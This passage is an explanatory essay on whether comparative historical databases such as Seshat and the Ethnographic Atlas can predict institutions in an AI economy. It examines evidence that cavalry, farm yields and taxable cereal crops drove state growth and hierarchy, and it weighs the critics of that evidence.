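# Can comparative historical databases predict which institutions and values follow an AI economy?

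## What the databases record and how they could support a forecast

A comparative historical database describes many past or non-industrial societies using the same variables (such as population, crops, weapons, forms of government, and marriage rules) so that researchers can compare them statistically. Anthropologists built the first large ones in the twentieth century from ethnographers' reports. Historians and archaeologists have since added others that follow states and settlements over thousands of years. Researchers search these databases for regularities, or patterns they claim hold across many societies. Several of the best-known regularities tie a society's institutions or values to its technology.

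If those ties are real, they bear on what may happen as machines take over cognitive labour, work done mainly by thinking, writing, calculating, planning or deciding. Earlier changes in technology may have altered who ruled, who had to work for whom and what people thought was right. We don't yet know whether coded historical data can help us predict the effects of the next change. In *New databases and testing theories of social evolution*, Peter Turchin says researchers can now test whether different technologies promoted more egalitarian or more despotic states. One obstacle he names is that researchers have no agreed method for linking variables across databases that use different units.

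### The main databases

The American anthropologist George Murdock compiled the Ethnographic Atlas, whose unit is the "society", usually a group of people who live in one place and have their own language. The Atlas covers 1,291 societies and over 90 traits, according to *D-PLACE* (Kirby, Gray and colleagues, 2016), the paper describing the online collection that now hosts it. The traits mainly concern kinship and marriage, but they also include subsistence, religion and the division of labour. Each society's data refer to a "focal year", which falls between 1900 and 1950 for 69% of the societies and before 1800 for only 3%. So the Atlas mostly describes small societies in the age of industrial empires, each at a single point in time.

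The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample is a smaller database related to the Atlas. Murdock and Douglas White chose its 186 cultures in 1969, avoiding closely related ones, and later researchers added hundreds of variables. The current release, Murdock and White (2025), *D-PLACE dataset derived from Murdock and White 1969 'Standard Cross-Cultural Sample'*, has 574 variables on gender and 455 on labour, but only six under "class" and four under "property". The codes for each culture describe one local group at one date. Murdock and Morrow (1970), in *Subsistence Economy and Supportive Practices*, warned that a code might therefore not hold for the larger society.

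Seshat: Global History Databank, which began in 2011, is designed to track change over time. It records data by polity, meaning an independent political unit of any size from a village to an empire. *The Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2020) explains how the team chose its cases. They divided the world into ten regions and marked out three fixed areas in each: one where centralised societies arose early, one where they arose late, and one in between. For Europe these are Latium, Iceland and the Paris Basin. The team later added five more areas. For each area they listed every polity that held it, century by century, from as early as 10,000 BCE to about 1900 CE. Upper Egypt, for example, passes from the New Kingdom through Kushite, Persian and Ptolemaic rule to Rome.

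Seshat's 2020 release contained 47,400 records on 374 polities and 136 variables. *The Polaris2025 Seshat Data Release*, by François, Chalstrey and colleagues, describes its successor, and Seshat's *Data* page now lists Polaris-2026 as the current version. Coverage differs by topic. In late 2025, Seshat's public site held 26,068 records on social complexity for 619 polities, compared with 17,536 records on warfare for 376 polities.

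Archaeologists can use house sizes to estimate inequality in places where no texts survive. The Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) project uses floor areas to calculate a Gini coefficient for each settlement, which is 0 if all the houses are the same size and close to 1 if one house has nearly all the space. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years*, a paper from the project, stresses that regional experts had to judge which remains were suitable. House area is a reasonable proxy for wealth. According to *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, its variation in preindustrial societies is proportional to income inequality and gives a conservative estimate of wealth inequality. The choice of what to excavate is a weaker point in the data. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological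 record* notes that excavators of large sites in Southwest Asia focused on public buildings, so much of the region's housing evidence comes from smaller sites.

For modern countries, the usual source is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, in which each observation covers one country in one year. Version 16 has 531 indicators and 251 indices built from them, according to V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026). Its index of liberal democracy covers 25,464 country-years from 1789 to 2025. Typically five or more experts rate each indicator, and a statistical model turns their ratings into a score with a sizable margin of error. For example, V-Dem puts the United States in 2025 at 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62.

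### How a judgement becomes a coded cell

A cell in Seshat might record whether the people of a certain polity smelted iron. A workshop of specialists first decides what the variable means. A research assistant then reads the published literature, enters a code, explains it in a paragraph and cites the sources. Finally, an archaeologist or historian of the region checks the entry.

If excavators have found direct evidence of smelting in a period, the code is "present". If they have found it only for the periods before and after, the code is "inferred present", on the assumption that nobody lost the craft and relearned it. If smelting began at some unknown point between 300 and 600 CE, the entry for those centuries allows both "present" and "absent". If the assistant finds nothing, the code is "suspected unknown". *An Introduction to Seshat* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2020) explains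 that only a specialist may change this to "unknown", because only a specialist can tell whether the evidence is lacking or the assistant has missed it.

Experts disagree on whether Memphis, the largest settlement of Old Kingdom Egypt, housed 30,000 or 50,000 people, and Seshat records both figures. An analyst must choose one, average them, or run the analysis with each. The choice makes little difference here if the analyst uses a logarithmic scale, as is common for populations. On that scale, the two figures are about 4.5 and 4.7, while a village of a hundred is 2 and a city of a million is 6.

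Errors matter more in yes-or-no variables, and many of these codes are inferred. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues used 36,000 Seshat data points to test what language models know about history. A third of those data points were "inferred present" or "inferred absent". Experts had reviewed 14,000 of the 36,000. From past experience, the team expects review to change fewer than 5% of codes. This suggests that research assistants make few mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the experts themselves are right.

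Careful coders can also disagree because their sources describe different groups of the same people. The Atlas lists the Pumé of Venezuela as getting about half their food from crops and pigs. A rival dataset by the archaeologist Lewis Binford records them as living entirely by hunting, gathering and fishing. Both may be correct. Kirby and colleagues point out that Murdock relied on a description of Pumé who lived along a river, while Binford relied mostly on work with Pumé of the savanna.

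### Proxies, gaps and the direction of cause

Many things that theories mention have left no direct trace, so researchers use a proxy, a measurable variable that stands in for one they cannot measure. Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time*, a visualisation of Seshat data, uses tons of the main carbohydrate crop per hectare as a proxy for agricultural productivity, and the variety and sophistication of a polity's military technology as a proxy for the intensity of conflict around it. The crop figure is close to agricultural productivity, but the weapons figure is a more doubtful measure of conflict, since a rich and well-organised state can afford more kinds of weapon whatever the danger. To that extent the proxy measures the state itself, which conflict was supposed to explain.

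Analysts must also decide how to handle gaps in the data. They can drop incomplete cases, which tends to remove the oldest and least documented societies, or they can impute, which means estimating each missing value from the known ones. If a polity's territory and population are on record but its number of administrative levels is not, an analyst might estimate four from similar polities. Good practice is to fill each gap several times with different plausible values and check whether the result holds. But the estimates come from relationships already in the data, so careless imputation can strengthen the pattern being tested. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) avoids this problem by using only non-imputed values. The worst option is to treat missing data as evidence that something was absent. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026),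 in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, recount how this mistake led to the retraction of one prominent Seshat study.

Then there is the direction of cause. Large states have better weapons, but did weapons make states large, or did large states pay for weapons? The second possibility is reverse causation, and a snapshot cannot rule it out. A time series gives more to work with. Turchin (2018), in *Fitting Dynamic Regression Models to Seshat Data*, sets out the method, known as lagged regression. In its simplest form it is

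Y(next century) = a + b × Y(now) + c × X(now) + error

Here Y might be the size of the state and X its weapons. The term with b accounts for the tendency of large states to stay large. If c is clearly above zero, weapons today help predict size a century later, even after accounting for size today. The analyst then swaps X and Y to test whether size predicts later weapons. If it does not, but weapons do predict later size, this is stronger evidence that weapons are the cause than data from a single date could provide.

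Finding that X came before Y supports the claim that X caused Y but doesn't prove it. When data are recorded in steps of a century, two things that drove each other within fifty years will look simultaneous. A common cause can also pass the test if it acts on X first and on Y later. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) shows how common causes can produce ordinary correlations. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes and have more IKEA stores, and national income is a likely link between all three.

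### Galton's problem

The Victorian statistician Francis Galton raised a problem that affects every database described here. Societies inherit customs from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours, so two societies that share a custom may be, in Galton's terms, copies of one original. Counting such copies as separate observations overstates the evidence.

Suppose a researcher has twenty societies and wants to know whether those that store grain also have hereditary chiefs. Thirteen have both and seven have neither. If the societies were independent and chiefs were assigned to thirteen of them at random, the chance that all thirteen would be the ones that store grain is 1 in 77,520. The match would therefore seem to be strong evidence that the two traits are linked.

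Now suppose the twenty societies descend from three ancestral peoples. Two had both grain stores and chiefs, and left eight and five descendant societies. The third had neither and left seven. If the descendants simply kept what they inherited, there are only three independent cases. When two of three peoples store grain and two have chiefs, the traits match perfectly by chance 1 time in 3.

Real descendants change some of what they inherit, so the evidence is usually worth more than three observations and less than twenty. A common approximation is

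effective number = n / (1 + k × r₁ × r₂)

where n is the number of societies, k is the average number of relatives each one has in the sample, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variation in the two traits that lie between lineages and not within them. In the example k is 5.9. If lineage accounts for 80% of the variation in both traits, the twenty societies are worth about four. At 50% they are worth eight, and at 20% about sixteen.

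Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, used simulations to measure how often related nations produce false correlations. They generated data for 236 imaginary nations in which two variables had no causal link but clustered in space or by cultural descent. An ordinary regression should report a false link about 5% of the time. It did so in up to 77% of runs when both variables were strongly clustered in space, and in 36% when they were strongly clustered by cultural descent. Popular remedies such as controlling for latitude or language family left the spatial figure above 50%. The team then reanalysed twelve published correlations using fuller information on how close nations are in geography and language, and six became compatible with no association. The original evidence for those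 six was therefore much weaker than it looked, though they may still be real, because this kind of correction also makes real effects harder to detect.

Careful sampling only partly solves Galton's problem. The Standard Cross-Cultural Sample was designed largely to avoid it, yet around half of its variables still cluster by descent or location, according to analyses cited by Bromham and colleagues. Seshat also spreads its sampling areas across the globe to avoid the problem, but the Roman Empire held several of them at once.

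### What a forecast needs

Suppose a regularity survives all this. To get from there to a forecast one needs a mechanism that explains the pattern, an input on which the mechanism depends, and some reason to think that the input is about to change. Three inputs come up again and again in theories about technology and institutions:

- **The value of labour** is what an additional worker adds to output, and so what others would pay, concede or coerce to get that work. How much of it workers can keep depends partly on their outside option, meaning what they get if they leave or refuse.
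- **Surplus** is output beyond what producers need to live and to go on producing. The part that matters most for power is appropriable surplus, which an outsider can see, store, carry off or tax at low cost.
- **Military technology** covers weapons, armour, mounts and fortifications, together with the organisation needed to use them.

One regularity can involve more than one input. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), a Seshat study of 17 possible causes of social complexity, found most support for a combination of agricultural productivity, which affects surplus, and military technology.

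A historical correlation can't support a forecast about new conditions unless we know the mechanism behind it. In an invented example, the databases show that rulers who employed many literate officials also accepted more legal limits on their own power. One explanation is that rulers needed these officials and had to keep them content because they could withhold their work. Another is that long-distance trade produced both, because merchants wanted written records and courts that could bind the king.

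The two explanations make the same predictions about the past, because no ruler could run a large state without human clerks. Their predictions differ once machines can do the clerks' work. Under the first explanation, the limits on rulers then lose their support, while under the second they last as long as the merchants do. Adding more past societies to the data would not show which explanation is right, since none of them stopped needing clerks while trade continued. Evidence about the mechanism itself might, from cases where officials refused to work and won something by it, or where trade collapsed and the clerks remained.

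Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos make a related criticism of cliodynamics, the branch of research that tests mathematical models of history against data. In their review of 127 works, they note that an association that recurs across polities does not demonstrate a mechanism. They also found that about 30% of the works engage with Seshat. If two findings rest on the same coded entries, they are not independent, because a single coding mistake could produce both.

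### Two stages of an AI economy

An AI economy can be divided into two stages. In the first, machines do most cognitive labour while people still do much of the physical work. In the second, machines do nearly all labour, including physical work. The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, is one rough measure of how far either stage has progressed. Because these definitions cover only labour, a forecast needs separate assumptions about surplus and military technology, which may change in either stage.

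The databases contain closer precedents for the first stage than for the second. Seshat covers mostly agrarian societies, where most people worked with their hands and a small minority were scribes, officials and priests. The first stage would replace the kind of work this minority did, and the databases include polities with many such people, with few and with none. The second stage would remove almost all need for human work, which every society in the databases depended on.

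## War, farming and the growth of states

The first regularity concerns the size of societies, which has grown from at most a few thousand people ten thousand years ago to more than a billion in the largest states today. Turchin and other Seshat researchers conclude from the databank that states grew mainly because cavalry and iron weapons had made war more dangerous. They rank the surplus from long-established, productive farming as the second cause.

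### One main dimension of complexity

*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) measures the growth of societies by combining 51 Seshat variables for 414 societies in 30 regions into nine characteristics. Three describe size: a polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest settlement. The other six are government, infrastructure, writing, types of text, money and levels of hierarchy. All nine tended to rise together, with pairwise correlation coefficients between 0.49 and 0.88.

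The team then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of variables that captures as much of the variation between cases as possible. A single sum captured 77% of the variation, so someone who knows that a society had judges, coins and a written literature can make a fair guess at its population. To test how well such guesses work in different places, the team left out one world region at a time and predicted each of its characteristics from the other eight, using relationships found in the rest of the world. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median score was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia.

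Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) repeats the analysis with 536 polities and puts the share at 79%, as the historian Walter Scheidel reports in *Toward a New Universal History?* (2026). In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) used a different imputation tool to fill the gaps in the same 51 variables and got 68%. They also found that societies of quite different types could have similar scores. Another group of critics, Tosh and colleagues, wanted to add population density as a dimension of complexity. In their *Reply to Tosh et al*, Currie and Turchin objected that a small, simple society can be very dense if it lives beside a rich source of food.

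One dimension was likely to capture a high share of the variation, because the nine characteristics would all be expected to increase together. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and adds that one dominant dimension can hide a lot of structure in the data. It gives the example of points along a wavy line that runs from left to right, where the wave is the most interesting feature even though the horizontal direction captures 98% of the variation.

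Shin and his co-authors found in the Seshat data that small polities grow mainly in population and territory. At about the level of complexity that Upper Egypt had reached by 3600 BCE, this growth slows and most of the change is in writing, texts and money. At a higher level, close to that of Upper Egypt in 2100 BCE, polities again grow mainly in size. They call these two points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold, and suggest that a polity can become only so large before it needs better ways to store and process information. Nearly all the Old World regions in the data followed this path, but those in the Americas did not.

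### How the team tested 17 explanations

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) examines the causes of social complexity. Its data cover 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE, with one observation per region per century. It measures three outcomes separately. Scale combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement in a logarithmic measure, where 6 corresponds to a polity of about a million people. Hierarchy is the average number of military, administrative and settlement levels. Governance is the share of 11 features that a polity had, including full-time bureaucrats, professional soldiers, examinations for officials, a legal code and courts.

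Each of the 17 predictors stands for a theory about why states grew:

- Two concern farming: its yield in tons per hectare, and the number of years since it became common in the region.
- Six come from theories in which states grow because they are useful. They cover public works, irrigation, cities, markets, money and written information.
- Two are population and territory, on the theory that sheer size creates a need for government.
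- Three concern conflict inside a society: class division, long chains of command, and cereal crops that elites can seize.
- Two concern religion: gods who punish wrongdoing, and human sacrifice.
- Two concern war with outsiders. MilTech summarises 46 yes-or-no entries on weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications. IronCav runs from 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry to 2 for one with both.

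The team used lagged regression with steps of a century, and allowed for the influence of nearby societies and of those that spoke related languages. Since each of the 17 predictors can be in the model or out of it, there are 131,072 possible combinations. The team fitted all the combinations they could and ranked them by the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of coefficients in the model, and L is its likelihood, meaning how probable the observed data are if the model is right. Lower scores are better. The first term penalizes complexity, so an extra predictor improves the score only if it raises ln(L) by more than 1.

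To handle gaps and disagreements in the data, the team imputed the predictors 20 times but did not impute the outcomes. They then resampled each imputed dataset 500 times, drawing whole regions rather than single centuries because observations from the same place are not independent.

### What survived, and how much it mattered

Four predictors appeared in the best model for each of the three outcomes, always with a positive effect. The table gives the statistical significance of each predictor, meaning how often an effect at least this strong would appear by chance if the predictor made no difference.

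| Predictor | Scale | Hierarchy | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| General military technology | not significant | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Farm yields | below 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Age of farming | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | not significant |

For scale, the equation is

Scale(next century) = −0.24 + 1.2 × Scale − 0.04 × Scale² + 0.10 × Yield + 0.00002 × Age + 0.16 × IronCav + error

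The variables on the right are all values for the present century. Each one-unit increase in scale means a tenfold increase in size. Having both iron and cavalry adds 0.32, so after a century a polity is about twice as large as it would otherwise be. An extra ton per hectare makes it about a quarter larger, and an extra thousand years of farming makes it about 5% larger.

These effects build up over time until the squared term, which holds back large polities, balances them. In a region with yields of one ton per hectare and 3,000 years of farming, but no iron or cavalry, the equation settles at a scale of about 4.6, which corresponds to some 36,000 people. With both iron and cavalry, it settles at about 6, or a million people. These levels are rough because the published coefficients are round numbers, but they show how a modest effect per century can add up to a large difference.

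The best models account for 89% to 92% of the variation in the three outcomes. Much of this is persistence from one century to the next. Without the terms for a polity's own past, the models account for 58% to 71%. Even that may overstate how much the theory explains, because weapons, yields and states all tended to grow over the period. The models also predicted outcomes in regions that the team had left out of the fitting, with scores of about 0.9, but persistence explains part of that accuracy too.

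Public works, class division and religion added little to the forecast. Large states did have roads, social classes and official priests, but once an analyst knows a state's present size, its farming and its weapons, knowing about its roads barely improves the estimate of its size a century later. Replacing the war variables with the best combination of useful-state variables raised the AIC by 23 to 63 points, depending on the outcome. By the usual rule, a gap of 10 leaves the weaker model with essentially no support. Class division, human sacrifice, moralizing gods and cereal crops each entered the best model for only one outcome, and none of these effects was significant. The team suggests that public works, markets and ideology help to maintain large states even if they don't make states grow.

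This is good evidence against the idea that such things drove growth from one century to the next, but weaker evidence that they had no effect at all. Because the regression uses steps of a century, it could miss a road network that let a state expand within a few decades. Crude measurement also makes a predictor's effect harder to detect, and the data on class distinguish only three levels. Written records and texts had a positive but non-significant effect on two of the three outcomes, whereas Shin and colleagues think that information-processing limited growth for a time. Both could be right, because a factor that matters only between two thresholds will look weak when an analyst averages its effect over everything from villages to empires.

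### From cavalry to very large empires

The most striking evidence is that very large empires appeared in each major part of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did, according to *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. Stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented effective horse riding, and mounted warfare spread south to the farming belt from about 1000 BCE. The biggest of the empires that followed covered more than 3 million square kilometres, and the maximum size stayed near that level for almost two thousand years.

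The scale equation implies a similar delay. In the example above, a polity that acquires iron and cavalry covers about two-thirds of the distance to its new level, on a logarithmic scale, in four centuries. According to the theory, societies spend this time adapting. Farming societies that faced mounted archers had to develop armour, crossbows, fortifications and their own cavalry, and badly organised societies lost out to better organised ones.

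Other weapons fit the pattern more loosely. The first states of more than 100,000 square kilometres, Akkad in Mesopotamia and Old Kingdom Egypt, arose after bronze weapons began to spread around 3000 BCE. New Kingdom Egypt grew beyond a million square kilometres in the age of the chariot. European colonial empires arose 300 to 400 years after effective gunpowder weapons appeared.

Farming led to large states much more slowly. The most common interval between its adoption and the first large state was two thousand years. Of 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, 23% still had no large state by 1500 CE, so farming alone was not enough, even over very long periods.

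### Does the causal reading hold?

In the regression, better weapons came before larger states. Reading this as cause and effect requires accepting that MilTech measures the threat a society faced. The team reasons that people pay for expensive armour and walls when their neighbours endanger them. The researchers had tried to measure war directly, using 17 indicators of the harm it did, but couldn't find enough information to include them in the main analysis. In the polities they could code well, the indicators and MilTech correlate above 0.9.

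That is reassuring, though well-coded polities may not be typical. A related problem is that coders for MilTech entered 1 if they had evidence that a society used a weapon and 0 if they had none. A literate empire that left inventories and carved battle scenes could therefore score higher than an equally well-armed people who left neither.

Reverse causation is another risk, since large states can afford better weapons. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues checked for this in *Rise of the war machines* (2021) by making military technology the outcome. Growth in world population, closeness to the Silk Routes and the arrival of iron and cavalry predicted better weapons. Societies also tended to have military technology similar to that of societies with related languages. Farm yields had a small effect that disappeared in some checks. A polity's size and the sophistication of its government had no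 detectable effect on its later weapons. Reverse causation is least plausible for cavalry, since no large state invented it and some states struggled to adopt it, including China, which had difficulty getting enough horses.

However, the same results suggest that IronCav may partly stand for belonging to a connected Eurasian world. Places near the Silk Routes received wheat, cattle, metalworking and new ideas as well as weapons, and the 17 predictors in the 2022 test do not include closeness to these routes. The terms for neighbouring and related societies deal with some of this, but perhaps not all. Part of the apparent effect of weapons may also be an effect of food, because iron axes cleared forests and iron ploughshares improved the soil. Iron and cavalry spread so closely together that the team could not separate their effects statistically. The team thinks cavalry was probably more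 important, because the time between the arrival of iron and the rise of very large empires varies much more from place to place than the time between the arrival of cavalry and the rise of those empires.

Galton's problem also applies here. Mounted warfare had a single origin, so its spread across Eurasia is closer to one event than to dozens of independent trials. The most informative comparisons are between Eurasia before and after 1000 BCE, and between Eurasia and the Americas. The team adds some cases in which weapons arrived suddenly from outside. After Spaniards brought horses to North America, the Comanche came to dominate the southern Great Plains. After Western arms reached Hawaii, King Kamehameha I used them to unite islands that four or more chiefdoms had ruled. These cases are closer to experiments than anything in the regression, but they are few, and the team chose them knowing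 their outcomes.

The search itself is another concern, because some of the 131,072 models will fit well by luck, and significance levels calculated after such a search look stronger than they are. Luck probably doesn't explain the result for IronCav, which came out far ahead for all three outcomes. But the team included IronCav because earlier work had linked cavalry to large states, so they were testing a theory against much of the same history that had suggested it. The result is therefore less surprising than a successful prediction about unfamiliar cases would be.

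The Inca Empire is the best-known exception. It was the only very large empire in the Americas before European conquest, and it had neither iron nor cavalry. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* suggests that llamas helped because they could carry an army's supplies. The Aztecs, who had to move everything on foot, controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. Scheidel doubts that llamas explain so large and varied an empire, and says the 2022 paper "papered over" the problem. One exception doesn't refute a statistical tendency, but it shows that a state could become very large without iron or cavalry, the two technologies that matter most in the model.

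### Cultural multilevel selection and its critics

*The Great Holocene Transformation* explains these findings with a theory called cultural multilevel selection. The theory holds that societies compete, mostly through war, and that competition eliminates those that are badly organised or whose members cooperate poorly. Deadlier weapons make defeat more damaging and so speed up the process. The survivors tend to be larger and more centralised, with more specialised institutions.

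In *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, the economist Oded Galor (2026) objects that the theory is about cooperation, which Seshat does not measure directly. The outcomes it records, such as large territories and central government, may accompany cooperation, but a ruler can also achieve them by force. Galor adds that societies destroyed by war leave fewer traces, so the sample over-represents cases where war made a society stronger.

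His most serious objection is that cooperative societies may be better at both fighting wars and building states, so a link between war and state growth may not show that one caused the other. Comparing war in one century with state growth in the next doesn't solve this, because a society that cooperates well in one century probably did so in the century before. Galor believes that habits of cooperation developed unevenly as people adapted to different environments, especially after the start of farming. In his view, war then enlarged states where those habits existed and broke societies apart where they did not.

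This argument is stronger against MilTech than against cavalry. The date cavalry reached a region depended a good deal on the region's distance from the steppe, which has little to do with how well its people cooperated. Still, societies had to organise themselves to adopt cavalry, and Galor is right that no natural experiment has exposed a broad sample of societies to war regardless of their capacity to cooperate. His own account has the same lack of data, since testing it would require a measure of cooperation from before the wars began.

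Two other critics, Gary Feinman and Nikolay Kradin, co-authored the 2022 study and reviewed the book in a 2026 forum in the journal *Cliodynamics*. Feinman calls the book a milestone but argues that Seshat's proxies for governance and inequality are too limited. The proxies may hide differences in how societies shared power and wealth, and archaeologists increasingly find that societies took varied paths. Kradin's review, *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, compares the book's conclusions with other databases, including a collection on chiefdoms at the University of Pittsburgh. He favours an explanation with many factors and several routes to the state. He also discusses whether a polity needs a bureaucracy to count as a state, a test that makes many ancient and medieval polities hard to classify.

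Scheidel's essay, from the same forum, is more favourable. He thinks historians have wrongly ignored this kind of work, and he shows how rarely they cite it. He is impressed by a simulation in which James Bennett reproduced the pattern of state formation across Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE using very few parameters. But Scheidel says he is writing about the book's place in scholarship, not its substance, so his essay does little to settle whether war was the cause.

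The forum contains no reply from Turchin. His July 2026 article, *What is society?*, puts cooperation at the centre of his research, but it responds to Mark Moffett's definition of society, not to these reviews.

### The size of a state and the treatment of its people

Even if war and farming made states grow, they didn't necessarily make them more or less oppressive. None of the three outcomes measures how rulers treated the people they ruled. The governance score rises if a polity has courts, whether or not those courts can overrule the king, and if it has professional soldiers, whether they guard a frontier or put down revolts. An empire built on slavery could therefore have the same score as a republic with broad rights.

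In *Peter Turchin's new book* (2025), a short summary, Turchin writes that competition between societies produced oppression and inequality but also institutions that improve welfare. Because the theory allows for both, it can't predict which to expect in a particular state without separate evidence about what rulers needed from their subjects and what the subjects could refuse.

The theory does predict which states survive. Until now, a large population has usually been a military advantage, because it supplied soldiers and the food and taxes to support them. If military strength stopped depending on population, states would still compete, but the advantage would go to those with more of whatever strength then depended on, such as energy, factories or advanced weapons. A state with few people could hold a large territory, and the threat of war would give rulers less reason to secure the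 cooperation of a large population.

Cavalry allowed fairly small nomadic peoples to threaten much larger farming societies, and the farmers ended up in bigger states because pooling their resources was their best defence. Another change in weapons could make states larger or smaller, depending on whether pooling resources still made them safer.

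## Grain, taxation and the first hierarchies

In the Seshat test, states grew faster where farms yielded more food. This fits an explanation of government that goes back to Adam Smith. Better farming produced a surplus, the surplus fed people who didn't farm, and some of those people became rulers, soldiers and officials. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that the amount of food mattered much less than how easily someone could take it. In their view, hierarchies arose where people lived on cereals such as wheat, rice and maize, because rulers can tax cereals. Large states did not arise where people lived on roots and tubers such as cassava, yams and taro, however productive the land was.

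### Why grain is easier to tax

A field of wheat ripens all at once. Farmers have to harvest it within a short period and store enough to last the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Dry grain also keeps well and has many calories for its weight, so he can carry it to a distant court. Cassava, by contrast, can stay in the ground until a family wants to eat it. It rots soon after harvest, and like other roots and tubers it is about 70% water, which makes it heavy to move.

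Suppose there are two villages of 100 families, and each village grows food worth 1,000 sacks of grain a year. Sending a collector and his men to either village uses up 40 sacks. In the grain village, he arrives just after the harvest, finds almost all of it in the barns and takes a fifth, which leaves him 160 sacks after the trip. In the cassava village, only about a week's food is above ground, worth some 20 sacks. Even if he takes all of it and none of it rots, he loses 20 sacks on the trip, so only the grain village can support a ruler.

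The grain village doesn't need a surplus for this to work. Suppose each family needs 10 sacks a year, so that 100 families eat the whole harvest. When the collector takes his fifth, the village can no longer feed everyone and its population falls. The families who remain have more land each, so each of them grows more. If, for example,

harvest = 100 × √(number of families)

then the population settles at 64 families. They grow 800 sacks, pay 160 and keep 640, which is exactly 10 each. The tax has created a lasting surplus by reducing the number of people who share the food. Mayshar and colleagues make this argument in general terms to show that a surplus can be the result of taxation and not its precondition. They add that, without someone to seize it, extra food would mostly have led to a larger population, as it apparently did when hunter-gatherers improved their techniques.

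Farmers can also choose what to plant. In the paper's formal model, they grow cereals only where the best cereal outyields the best root by enough to make up for what tax collectors or bandits will take. A state can cover its costs only where that advantage is large, however fertile the land is. The historian William McNeill describes farmers making this choice during the Dutch Wars of the sixteenth century, when villagers along the Spanish army's route began to grow potatoes. They had discovered that soldiers would empty a barn but wouldn't dig up a field.

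If the timing of the harvest helps tax collectors, states should have had more trouble where different crops ripened at different times. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (Sestito 2022), a preliminary draft, finds this pattern in the Ethnographic Atlas.

### Cereals and hierarchy in the Ethnographic Atlas

Mayshar and colleagues also use the Atlas. They measure hierarchy by the number of levels of authority above the local community, on a five-step scale: none, small chiefdoms, large chiefdoms, states and large states. They compare societies whose main crop was a cereal with all others, including those that did not farm.

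A simple comparison could mislead, because rulers may have made their subjects grow grain. The team therefore used an instrument, a variable that influences the supposed cause but should have no other connection with the outcome. Their instrument was how many more calories per hectare the best cereal could yield than the best root or tuber, given the local climate, rain-fed fields and simple farming methods. Rulers could not change this advantage, so the team used it to predict which societies grew cereals, and then tested whether the predicted cereal growers had more levels of authority. A one-standard-deviation increase in the advantage raised the chance that a society relied on cereals by about 20 percentage points.

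The table shows the estimated number of levels of authority that cereals added in each version of the analysis. As a rule of thumb, an estimate must be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Version of the analysis | Levels added by cereals | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| With the instrument | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| Also comparing only within continents | 0.89 | 0.45 |
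| Within continents, allowing for land productivity | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| Within continents, allowing for dependence on farming | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| With controls that an algorithm chose from a long list | 0.80 | 0.38 |

A large chiefdom and a state differ by one level of hierarchy. After controlling for cereals, the estimated effect of land productivity was −0.04 with a standard error of 0.09, so there is no sign that more productive land led to more hierarchy.

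The main difficulty is that land where cereals do much better than roots is usually good land in general. The cereal advantage and overall land productivity have a correlation of almost 0.8, so their effects are hard to separate. In a replication that shares the title *The Origin of the State*, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the Atlas results closely and then changed some of the choices behind them. When they capped the instrument's highest 3% of values, the estimate that allows for land productivity fell by half, and an estimate that large would appear by chance about 19% of the time if cereals had no effect. When they removed societies that did not farm, the effect of cereals was no longer significant in comparisons within continents. Among the remaining societies, those that depended more on agriculture had more hierarchy, whichever type of crop they grew. In one version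 with controls for climate zones, land productivity predicted hierarchy and cereals did not.

The Atlas alone therefore can't settle the dispute. It also has little information on taxation itself, the link that the theory depends on. The related Standard Cross-Cultural Sample has data on tax burdens for only 56 of the societies. Relying on cereals raised the burden by about one step on a three-step scale, but Mayshar and colleagues advise caution because the sample is small.

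### Ancient cities and the crops exchanged after 1492

Cook and colleagues examined only the Atlas results. The original paper has several other tests, one of which uses the wild relatives of crops to estimate which plants early farmers in each place could have domesticated. Territories where only cereals had wild relatives scored 0.53 higher on an index of government in 450 CE, which runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.38. Territories where both cereals and roots had wild relatives showed no such increase. This suggests that farmers with a choice avoided the crops that others could take from them.

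Cities show a similar pattern. The team divided the world's land into squares of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. About 21% of the squares with only wild cereals had a city by 400 CE, compared with 1.3% of the rest. Part of this gap exists because ancient cities clustered in a few regions, which is Galton's problem again. When the team compared only squares within the same modern country, the gap fell from about 20 percentage points to 10.

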